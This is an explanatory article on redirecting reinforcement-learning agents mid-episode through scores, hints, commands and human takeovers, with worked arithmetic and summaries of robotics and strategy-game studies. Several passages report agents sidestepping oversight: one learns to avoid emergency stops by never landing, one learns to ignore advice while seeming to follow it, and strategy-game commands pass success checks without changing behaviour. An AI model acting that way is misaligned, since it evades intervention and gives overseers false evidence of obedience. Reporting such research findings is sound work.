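# Redirecting a reinforcement-learning agent in real time: human direction during an episode

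## What does it mean to redirect a learning agent while it is acting?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, called episodes, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. An agent that learns alone usually drops a bad approach only after many failures, while a person watching may spot the mistake in seconds. In mid-episode redirection, that person gives input during an episode, which changes what the agent does in the rest of it.

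### How an agent gets stuck

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. The arm must align the card with the narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it only partly inserted. Suppose the arm keeps coming in at the wrong angle.

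An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and the gripper's position and outputs a small movement. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, uses the same task and runs the policy ten times a second, or about a hundred decisions in a ten-second attempt. A strategy, such as bringing the card in upright from above, shapes dozens of those decisions in a row. The reward is sparse. An image classifier gives 1 when the card is in the slot and 0 at every other moment, so an attempt that just misses the slot earns the same as one that never gets close.

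To connect a reward at the end with a movement near the start, the agent keeps a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Distant rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ at each step. With γ at 0.99, a success fifty steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Najar and Chetouani (2020) set out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s and corrects it after every step:

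Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α scales each correction. While every value and reward is still zero, the term in brackets is also zero, so a failed attempt changes no values.

Early luck can mislead the arm. On one early attempt it might come in tilted to the left and the card might happen to go in. If we treat the choice of approach as a single decision and set α to 0.3, the tilted approach now has a value of 0.3, while the upright one, which the arm has never tried, still has 0. Each later failure multiplies the tilted approach's value by 0.7. After ten failures in a row that value is about 0.008, still above zero, so an arm that always takes the highest-valued action will come in tilted again.

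The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries an action other than the one it rates highest. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability, say one in ten. But a single random movement does not produce a new approach, and at that rate the chance that any given five movements in a row are all random is one in 100,000. Luo and colleagues say that one of the main reasons for having a person step in is that a policy can settle into a habit that small changes do not improve.

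If that person then steers the card into place, the agent needs a way to learn from movements that its own policy did not choose, which is called off-policy learning. The formula above allows this because the correction depends on the action taken and the best action available next, regardless of who chose the first. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues built, uses a deep-learning algorithm of this type.

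### Before, after or during the attempt

Much human help comes before the agent's first attempt. For each task, Luo and colleagues typically collected 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure to train the reward classifier, along with 20 to 30 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot through the whole task. A person who helps in advance has to guess which mistakes the agent will make. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that a person who forbids dangerous actions during learning can wait to see which situations the agent gets into.

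Other help comes after the attempt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that shaped today's chatbots, people compare two finished answers or two clips of behaviour. A second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the agent trains to produce what that model predicts people will prefer. These comparisons come too late to help the attempts being judged, as do a teacher's step-by-step comments on a recording.

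Classifications of human feedback can omit this difference in timing. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions, including whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes, whether they speak up unasked or answer a query, and whether the feedback concerns one moment or a whole episode. If someone tells a household robot to stop and fetch the vacuum cleaner first, the feedback is instructive and proactive. But the scheme is meant for systems that convert feedback into a reward, and none of its dimensions records whether the feedback arrives in time to change the attempt.

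### Four kinds of input

Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy suits this purpose better. It defines advice as any signal a teacher can give without performing the task, which excludes demonstration. Advice that depends on the current moment is either feedback on past actions or guidance about future ones. Four kinds of input during an episode fit this scheme.

| Input | With the memory card | Najar and Chetouani's term | Left for the agent to work out |
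|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "Bad", as the card arrives tilted | Evaluative feedback | Which movement was at fault, and what to do instead |
| Hint | "Rotate a little to the right" | Low-level instruction | Every action after the next one |
| Command | "Back off and come in from above" | High-level instruction | The movements that carry it out |
| Takeover | The person steers the card upright | Demonstration | When to move like that unaided |

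A score carries the least information, and even less when the agent acts quickly. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER, an agent that learns only from a trainer's signals of approval and disapproval. They found that a trainer cannot label each decision when the agent makes several per second, as an arm making ten a second does, so TAMER can spread a score over recent actions. The trainer's standards may also drift. Knox and Stone suspected that people expect more as the agent improves, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) addresses feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour. Scores do have the advantage of requiring very little of the trainer, since someone who could never fly a helicopter can still tell when one is flying badly.

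People who can give only a score tend to use it to give hints. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 volunteers to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The volunteers could send only positive or negative messages, either in general or about a particular object, and were told that these were feedback. Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions could have earned that praise, so they must have meant "use this next". In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the program to accept guidance and reported significant improvements in learning on several measures.

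A hint does not state when it applies, so the agent has to infer whether "rotate right" applies to this tilt, to every tilt or only to this slot. A hint also takes time to say, and in a fast task the moment to act on it may have passed. "You should have rotated right" then has much the same content but refers to a past situation, and Najar and Chetouani class it separately as corrective feedback.

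A command can direct more of an agent's behavior with one message, but only if the agent can already carry it out. One way to build such an agent is to train a command-conditioned policy, which takes the current command as an input. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of this kind trained for a strategy game, with a second learned program issuing the commands.

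With all three kinds of advice, the agent still controls its own actions, so it may ignore the advice or carry it out badly. A takeover removes that uncertainty by giving the person control. In HIL-SERL, the operator can take over the arm with a 3D mouse at any time step, and can do so several times in one episode. In Johannsmeier and Narang's version, the operator holds down a button to pause the policy and pushes the arm by hand. The person must be able to do the task and must concentrate for as long as the takeover lasts. Control can also be shared. Najar and Chetouani describe a robot that executes a weighted average of its own chosen action and its supervisor's, which becomes a takeover if the weight on the robot's action falls to zero.

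### From the Advice Taker to robot arms

In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn from what people told it. Reinforcement-learning researchers took up teaching in the 1990s, largely because trial and error was so slow. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, looked for ways to speed it up. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, by Clouse and Utgoff (1992), the learner received extra reward for actions that the teacher proposed. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer watch the learner and write instructions for it at any time in a simple programming language. Their method inserted the instructions directly into the network that estimated values, and later trial and error refined them. Good advice raised the expected reward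 at whatever stage of training it was given. Knox and Stone credited this work as pioneering but objected that it excluded people who could not program, so they relied on simple approval and disapproval instead. Human takeovers came from imitation learning, a history traced in *UniIntervene++* (2026). In an algorithm named DAgger, an expert supplied the right action for situations that the learner had reached by itself. Its successor HG-DAgger let the supervisor decide when to take control, and HIL-SERL combined such takeovers with off-policy deep learning. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with human takeover kept as a backup.

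### Rescuing an attempt and teaching the agent

All four kinds of input can rescue the current attempt, so that the card goes in this time, and can also teach the agent, so that the arm approaches differently next time. These two effects are easy to confuse.

Najar and Chetouani's account of where advice enters the agent helps to separate them. Advice can change the reward, the value function, the policy or only the current decision. They call the last option decision biasing, and it leaves the other three unchanged. After its ten failures, the arm has a value of 0.008 for the tilted approach and 0 for the upright one. A hint adds a temporary bonus of 0.5 to the upright approach, so the arm comes in upright. If the card goes in and the agent learns from the attempt in the ordinary way, the value of the upright approach rises to 0.3, and the arm chooses it next time without a hint. If the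 card catches and the attempt fails, the value stays at 0, the bonus disappears and the arm returns to the tilted approach. In both cases, the agent can learn only from the reward, not from the hint itself. An agent that has stopped learning, as many do once they are in use, can therefore obey a person perfectly and repeat the mistake in the next episode.

It is just as common for feedback to teach the agent without rescuing the current attempt. A "bad" that arrives after the card has jammed may improve the next attempt, but this one is lost. Even a prompt score may not help within the episode, depending on how the agent uses it. TAMER updates its prediction of the trainer's approval at each time step and then takes the action with the highest prediction, so disapproval can change the very next action. Sophie, which used Q-learning, did not react this way. The volunteers saw her improve in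 jumps, typically when she started again after a failure. About 70 per cent of their messages were positive, and Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on negative ones because the robot seemed to ignore them. With the undo response they proposed, a negative message could sometimes rescue the attempt by making the robot reverse its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it has just picked up.

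When volunteers praised the empty bowl as a hint to Sophie, the algorithm treated the praise as applying to the current state of the kitchen. The praise therefore could not send her to the bowl, and the algorithm credited whatever she had just done.

Abel and colleagues show how one intervention can both correct an agent's current action and affect what it learns. In their framework, a person sits between the agent and its environment and can change the actions that go out or the observations and rewards that come back. In their example, the agent moves through a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When it tries to step into lava, the person blocks the action, which protects it this time, and sends back a penalty at least as bad as the lava's, which makes it less likely to try the step again. Blocking the step without the penalty would still protect the agent this time but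 would do much less to discourage the step later. HIL-SERL also uses a human takeover for both purposes, since the operator's movement drives the arm immediately and the system stores it for later learning.

The effect of a person's direction on the current episode and its effect on what the agent learns need separate measurements. Success rates from episodes in which a person may step in include every attempt that the person saved, so they can be high even if the agent has learned nothing. To measure teaching, researchers have to test the agent without the person's help. Thomaz and colleagues scored each volunteer on how much of the cake Sophie could finish by herself after the training ended, and all but one of the 18 taught her the task.

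## How much trial and error can one instruction save?

Measuring how much practice a person's direction saved requires knowing how much the agent would have needed to reach the same level alone. On a real robot, that means running the training twice, with and without direction. If the task is simple enough, the saving can be calculated with arithmetic instead.

### Twenty strategies, one of them good

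In an invented example, a robot arm has 20 strategies for inserting a card. One works in 60 per cent of episodes and each of the other 19 works in 10 per cent, but the arm starts with no information about which is the good one. A few trials of each will not reliably identify it, because a bad strategy can succeed twice by chance and the good one can fail three times in a row.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far luck can mislead. If the arm tries a strategy n times, the chance that the measured success rate comes out too high by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for a rate that comes out too low. The arm will pick the right strategy as long as every measured rate is off by less than half the gap between 60 and 10 per cent, so t is gap/2. With K strategies that can each err in two directions, the total chance of a misleading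 result is at most 2K × e^(−n × gap²/2). Setting this equal to the risk of error that the engineers will accept, and solving for n, gives

n = (2 / gap²) × ln(2K / risk)

With a gap of 0.5, 20 strategies and a 5 per cent risk, n is 8 × ln 800, or about 54 episodes per strategy and 1,080 in all.

If a person watches for a minute and says "come in from above", the arm only has to check whether that strategy belongs with the 60 per cent or the 10 per cent, instead of comparing all 20. The midpoint, 35 per cent, can serve as the threshold. With one strategy and one possible direction of error, 2K becomes 1, so the check takes 8 × ln 20, or about 24 episodes. If the person is wrong one time in five, and the arm then falls back on the full search, the expected total is 24 + 0.2 × 1,080, or about 240 episodes, which still saves more than three quarters of the practice.

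The comparison is slightly unfair, because the arm can use a 35 per cent threshold only if someone has told it roughly what good and bad success rates look like. With that information, it could also search better alone, by trying strategies in random order and stopping at the first to pass. Each test would have to be stricter to keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, and would take 48 episodes. The arm would find the good strategy after 10.5 tests on average, or 504 episodes. But the fallback after bad advice would also take fewer episodes, so the expected total with the person's help drops to about 120. The advice then reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 4.2 instead of 4.5, so the threshold explains little of the saving.

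The number of alternatives matters much more. With 200 strategies, the full search takes 14,400 episodes, while checking the one the person named still takes 24. The size of the gap matters too. If the best strategy worked 20 per cent of the time instead of 60, the full search would take 26,740 episodes and the check would take 600. A person is also less likely to spot such a small difference by eye.

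### A lock with ten steps

An agent rarely starts with a list of strategies. With a sparse reward, it has to build a strategy from single actions, which can take far more trial and error than choosing from a list. In a second invented example, a lock takes ten steps to open. Each step offers four actions, only one of which is right, and the reward comes only when the lock opens. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random needs that many episodes on average. A person who knows the combination, and names the right action whenever the agent picks a wrong one, needs to make at most ten corrections if the agent remembers them. If the agent keeps choosing at random, the person will have to make about seven or eight corrections in every episode.

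Comparing a million episodes with ten corrections exaggerates the value of the corrections, because blind random choice is about the worst way to explore. The lock has only ten situations with four actions each, or 40 pairs to try. If the agent can see how far it has got, it can keep the actions that moved it forward and try the alternatives one at a time at the next step. It then fails at most three times per step and opens the lock by the 31st episode. Compared with this method, the ten corrections save at most 30 failed episodes, so most of the million episodes were due to poor exploration.

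But the better explorer depends on visible progress. If a wrong action looks identical to a right one until the end, the agent can do no better than avoid repeating a sequence, which still takes about 524,000 episodes on average. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that a learner in a branching task with one reward may, in the worst case, have to explore every path.

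| How the agent opens the lock | Episodes | Messages from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,048,576 on average | None |
| Each sequence once, progress hidden | About 524,000 on average | None |
| One action at a time, progress visible | At most 31 | None |
| Person says "wrong" before a step takes effect | 1 | At most 30 |
| Person names the right action before a step takes effect | 1 | At most 10 |

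Until its first success, an ordinary Q-learning agent moves at random, much like the blind searcher. Whitehead (1991) calculated how long this lasts in an idealised class of tasks where the agent can reverse any action with another. If random actions lead away from the goal more often than towards it, as when a robot tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, the expected time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. For example, if 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance lead away, each extra step in that greatest distance multiplies the time by roughly 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and ten extra steps multiply it by about seven. The proof covers only agents whose values all start at zero, though Whitehead expected the same of any method that begins with an unbiased search.

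Whitehead then added a critic who watches the agent and comments on some of its actions, saying only whether each was right. With the critic's help, the time grows at most in proportion to the number of situations in the task. Commenting on one step in ten instead of every step raises this limit only tenfold. However, the agent has moved on to the next situation by the time it receives the comment, which is of no use there. If the agent can undo the step, or abandon the attempt and start again, the limit depends only on the length of the best solution, not on the size of the task.

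### Ending a doomed attempt early

Abandoning an attempt early shortens each failure, even if the number of failures stays the same. If a person stops the blind searcher at its first wrong step on the lock and makes it start again, it still needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. But each episode lasts an average of 1.33 steps instead of ten, so the total falls from about 10.5 million steps to 1.4 million.

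The arm with 20 strategies gains in the same way. About 945 of the 1,080 episodes in its full search will fail. If each episode lasts a hundred steps and a person can recognise a failing one by step 30, stopping the failures there cuts the search from 108,000 steps to about 42,000. But if the person also stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded, the 60 per cent strategy will appear to succeed only 30 per cent of the time. That is below the threshold, so the arm would reject the only strategy worth having.

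In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used a learned predictor, rather than a person, to end a language-model agent's attempts early. They trained a small network to judge, from the agent's actions and the responses to them, whether an unfinished attempt resembled earlier successes or earlier failures at the same task. While the agent trained on simulated customer service for a shop, the system ended an attempt once the predictor was confident either way and used the predicted outcome as the reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3 per cent, and the trained agent's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of the rate from ordinary training.

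A cruder method limits the length of every attempt. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the DeepScaleR project began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) and raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000 during training. The project reported using about 3,800 hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout. The survey also warns that stopping an attempt early changes what the agent learns from, so a designer has to decide how to score an unfinished attempt. Gill and colleagues scored it as if the outcome they predicted had happened, so a wrong prediction gives the agent the wrong reward.

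An agent also learns less from being stopped than from being corrected. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied agents whose only human input is an emergency stop, recorded as a reward of −1, with 0 for every other step. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, the agent can learn the whole task from the stops, because only that policy avoids them. When the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular disaster, a great many policies never trigger a stop, and most of them are useless. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the supervisor stopped the craft whenever it came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which also keeps it close to its starting policy, landed.

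### How few answers are enough?

On the lock, ten answers can replace an exponential search. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved something similar in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* for tasks with too many situations to list. In any situation it reaches, their agent can ask an expert which action the expert would take. The expert need not be perfect, since the agent only aims to do nearly as well as the expert.

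The proof needs two more assumptions. The expert's value function must be a weighted sum of d features that the agent can already measure, such as distances and angles, although the weights are unknown. The agent must also be able to return to the previous situation after trying an action, which is possible in a simulator but not for an arm that has just bent a card.

Their algorithm, DELPHI, works by guessing and checking:

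1. It picks the most optimistic set of weights that fits every answer so far.
2. It acts on them, checking at each step whether some action makes the predicted value equal the immediate reward plus the predicted value of what follows.
3. If no action does, the weights must be wrong, so it asks the expert what to do there and returns to the first step.

Each answer adds an equation that the earlier ones did not imply. With d unknown weights and no measurement error, the agent can therefore run into at most d + 1 such contradictions. With measurement error, the number of questions is still roughly proportional to d and does not depend on the task's length. Without an expert, some tasks that meet the other two assumptions require any algorithm to explore for an exponentially long time. In most known examples, a single question would be enough, because learning one correct action among an enormous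 number effectively solves the task.

Even an agent that asks few questions may explore a great deal between them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Amortila and colleagues' guarantee allows for d²H⁵A/ε⁴ steps of practice when the weights are of size one, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps in the task, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall. For 20 features, ten steps, four actions and a shortfall of 0.1, this is 1.6 trillion steps, far more than the blind searcher needs on the ten-step lock. The formula gives a lower figure than blind search only for longer tasks. At 30 steps it gives about 4 × 10¹⁴, while a four-action lock of that length has about 10¹⁸ sequences.

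Amortila and colleagues also showed that the number of questions cannot fall much further. In the worst case, an agent with a reasonable limit on exploration needs at least about √d questions, or about d if only the expert's choices, and not the expert's values, follow a simple weighted rule. In their hard case, which resembles the lock, the agent has to find a hidden string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and each answer from the expert reveals only one.

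Another assumption, that the agent can represent the expert's policy, may matter more when the expert is human. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers an agent that has to choose its policy from a fixed set, such as all the policies a given neural network can represent. If the expert's policy is in the set, the number of questions the agent needs to ask grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. If it is not, the agent may need about as many questions as there are policies in the set, even when one of them earns as much as the expert's. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the same result, describes a task in which this happens. The expert rates every early action as equally good, because it can still collect the full reward at the end whatever it does first. The agent cannot copy that last step, so its reward depends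 on the early choice, and the expert's accurate ratings do not help it choose.

The 2023 paper calls it unreasonable to assume that a neural network can reproduce a human adviser's policy. Robots have the same difficulty. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a manipulator that can bring a peg close to a hole but, having no sense of touch, cannot insert it as a person would. Advice to bring the peg close and feel for the hole would therefore suit a person but not that robot.

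Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how much an answer costs. Earlier theory, which counted whole annotated episodes, had found that asking an expert during learning is in general no better than copying recorded demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single situations instead and found that asking is better if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss of reward and an answer does not cost too much more than one step of a recorded demonstration. If a mistake loses at most a twentieth of the total reward, for example, an answer has to cost well under 20 times as much as a recorded step. The proof again assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. In four simulated movement tasks with trained networks as the experts, a learner that asked could often match one that copied while using half as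 many labelled situations, though it gained less on the easier tasks.

Human experts also give inconsistent answers. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) allows for this and limits the number of questions according to how often the best policy reaches situations where the best action is only slightly better than another. Inconsistent answers do little harm when one action is clearly better.

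### Advice that lasts for several steps

These theories count answers about one situation at a time, but someone who says "go right" usually means "keep going right". The agent in *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) interprets the phrase that way. Advice immediately overrides the agent's own choice and stays in effect for a set number of steps, like a push that keeps an object moving until friction stops it. The agent also stores the advice for every situation it passes through during those steps and follows it again on later visits, unless the person gives different advice there. In situations without stored advice, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

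Krening sets the duration by multiplying the desired number of seconds between pieces of advice by the number of decisions the agent makes per second, and suggests starting with two to eight seconds. For an arm that makes ten decisions a second, one word of advice would cover 20 to 80 of the hundred decisions in an attempt.

Krening tested the agent in a Minecraft-style game in which it has to find an injured person and bring them to an exit near a radiation leak. When each word of advice lasted five steps, "down" and then "right" were enough for the agent to finish in ten steps with a reward of 102, in every episode from the first. If each word had lasted one step, the same route would have taken ten words. With four words, the agent took a detour away from the radiation and finished in 12 steps with a reward of 100. In both cases the advice removed all the trial and error. But the method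 suits this game because the right direction stays the same for several steps. Lasting advice would not help on the lock, where the right action at one step gives no clue to the next.

In a second set of simulations, a program stood in for the teacher and gave advice at a random 20, 50 or 90 per cent of time steps. When each piece of advice lasted one step, more advice led to more reward and shorter episodes, and even 20 per cent was better than none. At the 20 per cent level, making advice last five steps helped the agent in early episodes but left it with a worse policy, because it carried advice into squares next to a wall and kept walking into the wall. Krening attributes this to the simulated teacher's random timing and argues that a person would have seen the problem and given another instruction. That is plausible, but it means that the person has to keep watching for lasting advice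 to save words.

Krening also compared the agent with Policy Shaping, a method that learns from praise and criticism. The simulated teacher had the same knowledge in both cases, but for Policy Shaping it could only approve or disapprove of the agent's last action. The agent that took advice 20 per cent of the time learned faster than the one that received criticism 98 per cent of the time. Some of this difference arises because the advice "right" rules out three of the four directions, while the criticism "bad" rules out one.

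Twenty-four people who were not experts in machine learning then trained both agents by voice. They gave about the same amount of input to each. The agent that took advice needed less training time, finished in fewer steps and earned more reward, and people found it less frustrating.

### The person's time and the better strategy

These calculations count the agent's practice time but not the person's time. Naming a strategy takes a few seconds, but stopping doomed attempts means watching every attempt. At ten steps a second, the arm's full search takes three hours unattended. If a person stops each failure at step 30, the search takes 110 minutes less, but the person has to concentrate without a break for the remaining 70. That may be worthwhile on a physical robot, but it rarely will be in a simulator that runs thousands of attempts at once.

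The sums also assume that the person's strategy is either the best one or bad enough to fail the check. Good advice can still keep the agent from finding a better strategy. Krening's agent always follows advice where it has any, so it would never discover that the detour loses two points. A designer could let the agent sometimes try its own choice, but Krening found that people became more frustrated and less certain when the agent followed advice only some of the time.

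Over a long working life, the loss from following advice that isn't the best can outweigh the saving. Suppose one of the arm's other 19 strategies works 90 per cent of the time, but the person names the one that works 60 per cent of the time. The named strategy passes the check after 24 episodes, and the arm never tries the better one. To tell 90 per cent from 60 with the same 5 per cent risk, a full search would need 149 episodes per strategy, or 2,980 in all, and most would fail. Even so, after about 7,300 episodes the arm that searched would have more total successes than the arm that took the advice. At ten seconds an episode, that is about 20 hours of work.

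## Can a trained agent switch strategy on command?

An agent can also search for strategies before anyone needs them. If engineers vary the commands throughout training and reward the agent for following them, it can learn many strategies in a single command-conditioned policy, which takes the current command as one of its inputs. When a person later says "come in from above", the agent has already done the trial and error, so the command takes effect at its next decision.

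It is hard to tell whether an agent has learned to follow commands. In the strategy game that Leenders and colleagues studied, two kinds of command changed the agent's behavior and two had no visible effect, although all four had scored close to their targets or better in training.

### Learning to follow advice before learning the task

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, divided training into stages. Simulated agents began with easy tasks, in which a coach gave them advice such as "head west" and rewarded them for following it. Following a compass direction is much easier than solving a maze, so the agents learned quickly. Rewards did not work as well for more abstract advice. A simulated four-legged robot made little progress when the coach gave it only a waypoint, a spot further along the route. In such cases the coach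 steered the agent with a simpler form of advice that it had already learned to follow, and a second policy learned to produce the same movements in response to the abstract form.

The coach then guided the agent through new and harder tasks, while another policy learned to copy the resulting actions without seeing the advice. This copying is the distillation in the paper's title. Once trained, the new policy does the task alone and takes no commands, but the policy that follows advice can still be used for the next task.

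In a small maze, the four-legged robot coached with waypoints reached the goal in about 80 per cent of attempts after 300,000 steps of training. A robot that learned only from rewards never reached it in that time. After a million rewards, the second robot was nearly perfect, while coached robots levelled off. In simpler mazes, the best form of advice needed less than a twentieth of the supervision that frequent rewards did, even including the first stage. The supervision saved made up for that stage after four new mazes. This comparison treats one reward from a program as equal to one piece of advice from a person, so it is a poor measure of the time people would spend.

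Most of the coaches were programs, but in a small test, Berkeley researchers coached the four-legged robot for 30 minutes by clicking on a screen. The resulting policy did about as well as one that had received 3,000 more pieces of scripted feedback, though there were only two runs per condition.

Watkins and colleagues also point out that an agent trained this way can learn to ignore the advice. If "open the door" only ever comes when a door is in front of the agent, the agent can learn to open any door it faces, whatever it is told. It will appear to follow the advice until someone wants it to leave a door shut.

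### Sixteen commands in a strategy game

Leenders and colleagues trained their policy to play MicroRTS, a small strategy game that researchers use as a test bed. Each side has workers that gather resources and construct buildings, including a barracks that produces three types of soldier. Light units are fast and take few resources to produce, heavy units are slow and strong, and ranged units attack from a distance but die easily. The policy, which the researchers call the executor, controls every unit on its side. It always has one command in each of four slots.

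| Slot | Commands | Example of a test for success |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Stabilize, grow, hold, double barracks | Grow: at least one more worker within 300 time steps |
| Army composition | Light, heavy, ranged, or any two of these | Heavy: at least three new soldiers, at least 75 per cent of them heavy |
| Military posture | Offense, defense, split, flank | Offense: most of the army near enemy targets for at least half the time |
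| Worker policy | Economy only, harass | Harass: a worker in the enemy's half for 40 steps in a row |

Taking one command from each of four sets, which contain four, six, four and two commands, gives 192 combinations. A command ends in success, failure or a timeout, and the program determines which by measuring the state of the game.

During a game, a bandit algorithm issues the commands instead of a person. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options with uncertain results, balancing trying new options against reusing ones that have worked. This one records which combinations have won against which kinds of opponent. About every 150 steps, it compares what the agent has seen of the enemy with that record and decides whether to change a command. The study can therefore show whether a policy follows commands, but not whether people would give good ones in time.

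The commands enter the network through a method called feature-wise linear modulation. The network first turns the map into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each of which responds to some pattern on the board. A small additional network converts the four commands into two numbers for each channel, γ and β, and adjusts the channel's values f at every position:

f′ = (1 + γ) × f + β

When γ is 0.5 and β is 0, a channel's output is multiplied by 1.5. When γ is −1 and β is 0, the output becomes zero, and the rest of the network acts as if the pattern that channel detects were absent. A new command changes γ and β immediately, without retraining.

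### How training enforces obedience

The obvious way to teach obedience is to add a bonus for it to the game reward. But the designer then has to guess the size of the bonus. If it is too large, the agent follows orders at the expense of winning, and if it is too small, the agent ignores them. Leenders and colleagues set a minimum standard for each command instead:

maximise J(θ), subject to ρ_c(θ) ≥ 0.8 for every command c

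Here θ stands for the network's weights, J is the expected game reward, and ρ_c is the share of completed attempts at command c that succeed. The executor should play as well as it can while carrying out each command at least 80 per cent of the time.

To approximate this, the training algorithm gives every command a multiplier λ_c, which sets how much obeying that command counts. For each action, it estimates the advantage, a measure of how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. It does this once for the game reward and once for each of the four slots, puts the five estimates on a common scale, and adds them up:

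A = A_game + λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + λ₃A₃ + λ₄A₄

Each λ in the sum belongs to the command now active in that slot. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers according to how often the commands have succeeded recently:

λ_c ← λ_c + 0.01 × (0.8 − recent success rate)

If a command succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its multiplier rises by 0.002 per round. Every multiplier starts at 0.3, so at that rate it would reach the maximum of 1 after 350 of the run's roughly 8,370 rounds. If a command succeeds 95 per cent of the time, its multiplier falls, which leaves the agent freer to concentrate on winning. To guard against hopeless commands, the algorithm drops a multiplier to its minimum of 0.05 if it stays near the maximum for 100 rounds while the command's success rate remains below target without improving. The multiplier stays at the minimum until the success rate picks up.

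The executor also needs practice with commands that a sensible player would rarely give. Random schedules supplied the commands for the first 40 per cent of training, and after that the bandit supplied them in at most 60 per cent of games. By the end of training, all 16 commands had success rates between 75 and 100 per cent.

### What the commands changed

A success rate measures how often the requested result occurred, but that result might have occurred without the command. To test whether the command made a difference, Leenders and colleagues froze the executor, removed the bandit and opened every game with the same four commands. Once the agent had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and at least one soldier, they gave it either a reference set (hold, light, defense, economy only) or the same set with one command changed. They played 134 games against three opponents and measured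 what happened in the 300 steps after giving the agent either set.

| Changed command | Success rate in training | What they measured | Reference set | Changed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Heavy | 75% | Heavy units' share of new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| Ranged | 80% | Ranged units' share of new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| Offense | 79% | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
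| Harass | 79% | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The economy and army commands worked. After "offense" the army did not advance, and after "harass" the workers did not go forward.

A single switch could decide a game. Against coacAI, a scripted program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition, the agent won all eight games when it stayed with light units. When it received the command "heavy" at the same point in the game, it then built only heavy units and lost all eight. The games were identical up to the switch, so the command must have caused the difference. The comparisons with the other two opponents are less exact because those opponents act partly at random from the first step. Against one of them, obiBotKenobi, the agent won all seven games without the "ranged" command and one of eight with it.

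The perfect scores for army composition are due in large part to the network's design. A separate component that receives only the commands as input sets how strongly to favour light, heavy or ranged units, and for single-type commands it adds a fixed bonus to the requested type. The network has no similar mechanism for training more workers, so "grow" is better evidence that a policy can learn to follow commands from constraints and rewards. That command produced one or two extra workers.

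### Why a useless command can pass

Leenders and colleagues give three reasons why a command can meet its target without doing anything.

The success rate depends on when the command arrives. The rules allow "offense" only once the agent has an army, so training mostly tested that command when an attack was easy or already under way. In custom mid-game positions with six soldiers, the agent passed the test for "offense" in all eight attempts, but its army advanced just as far under every other posture. In the games against coacAI, where the command came shortly after the opening, the agent failed all eight times.

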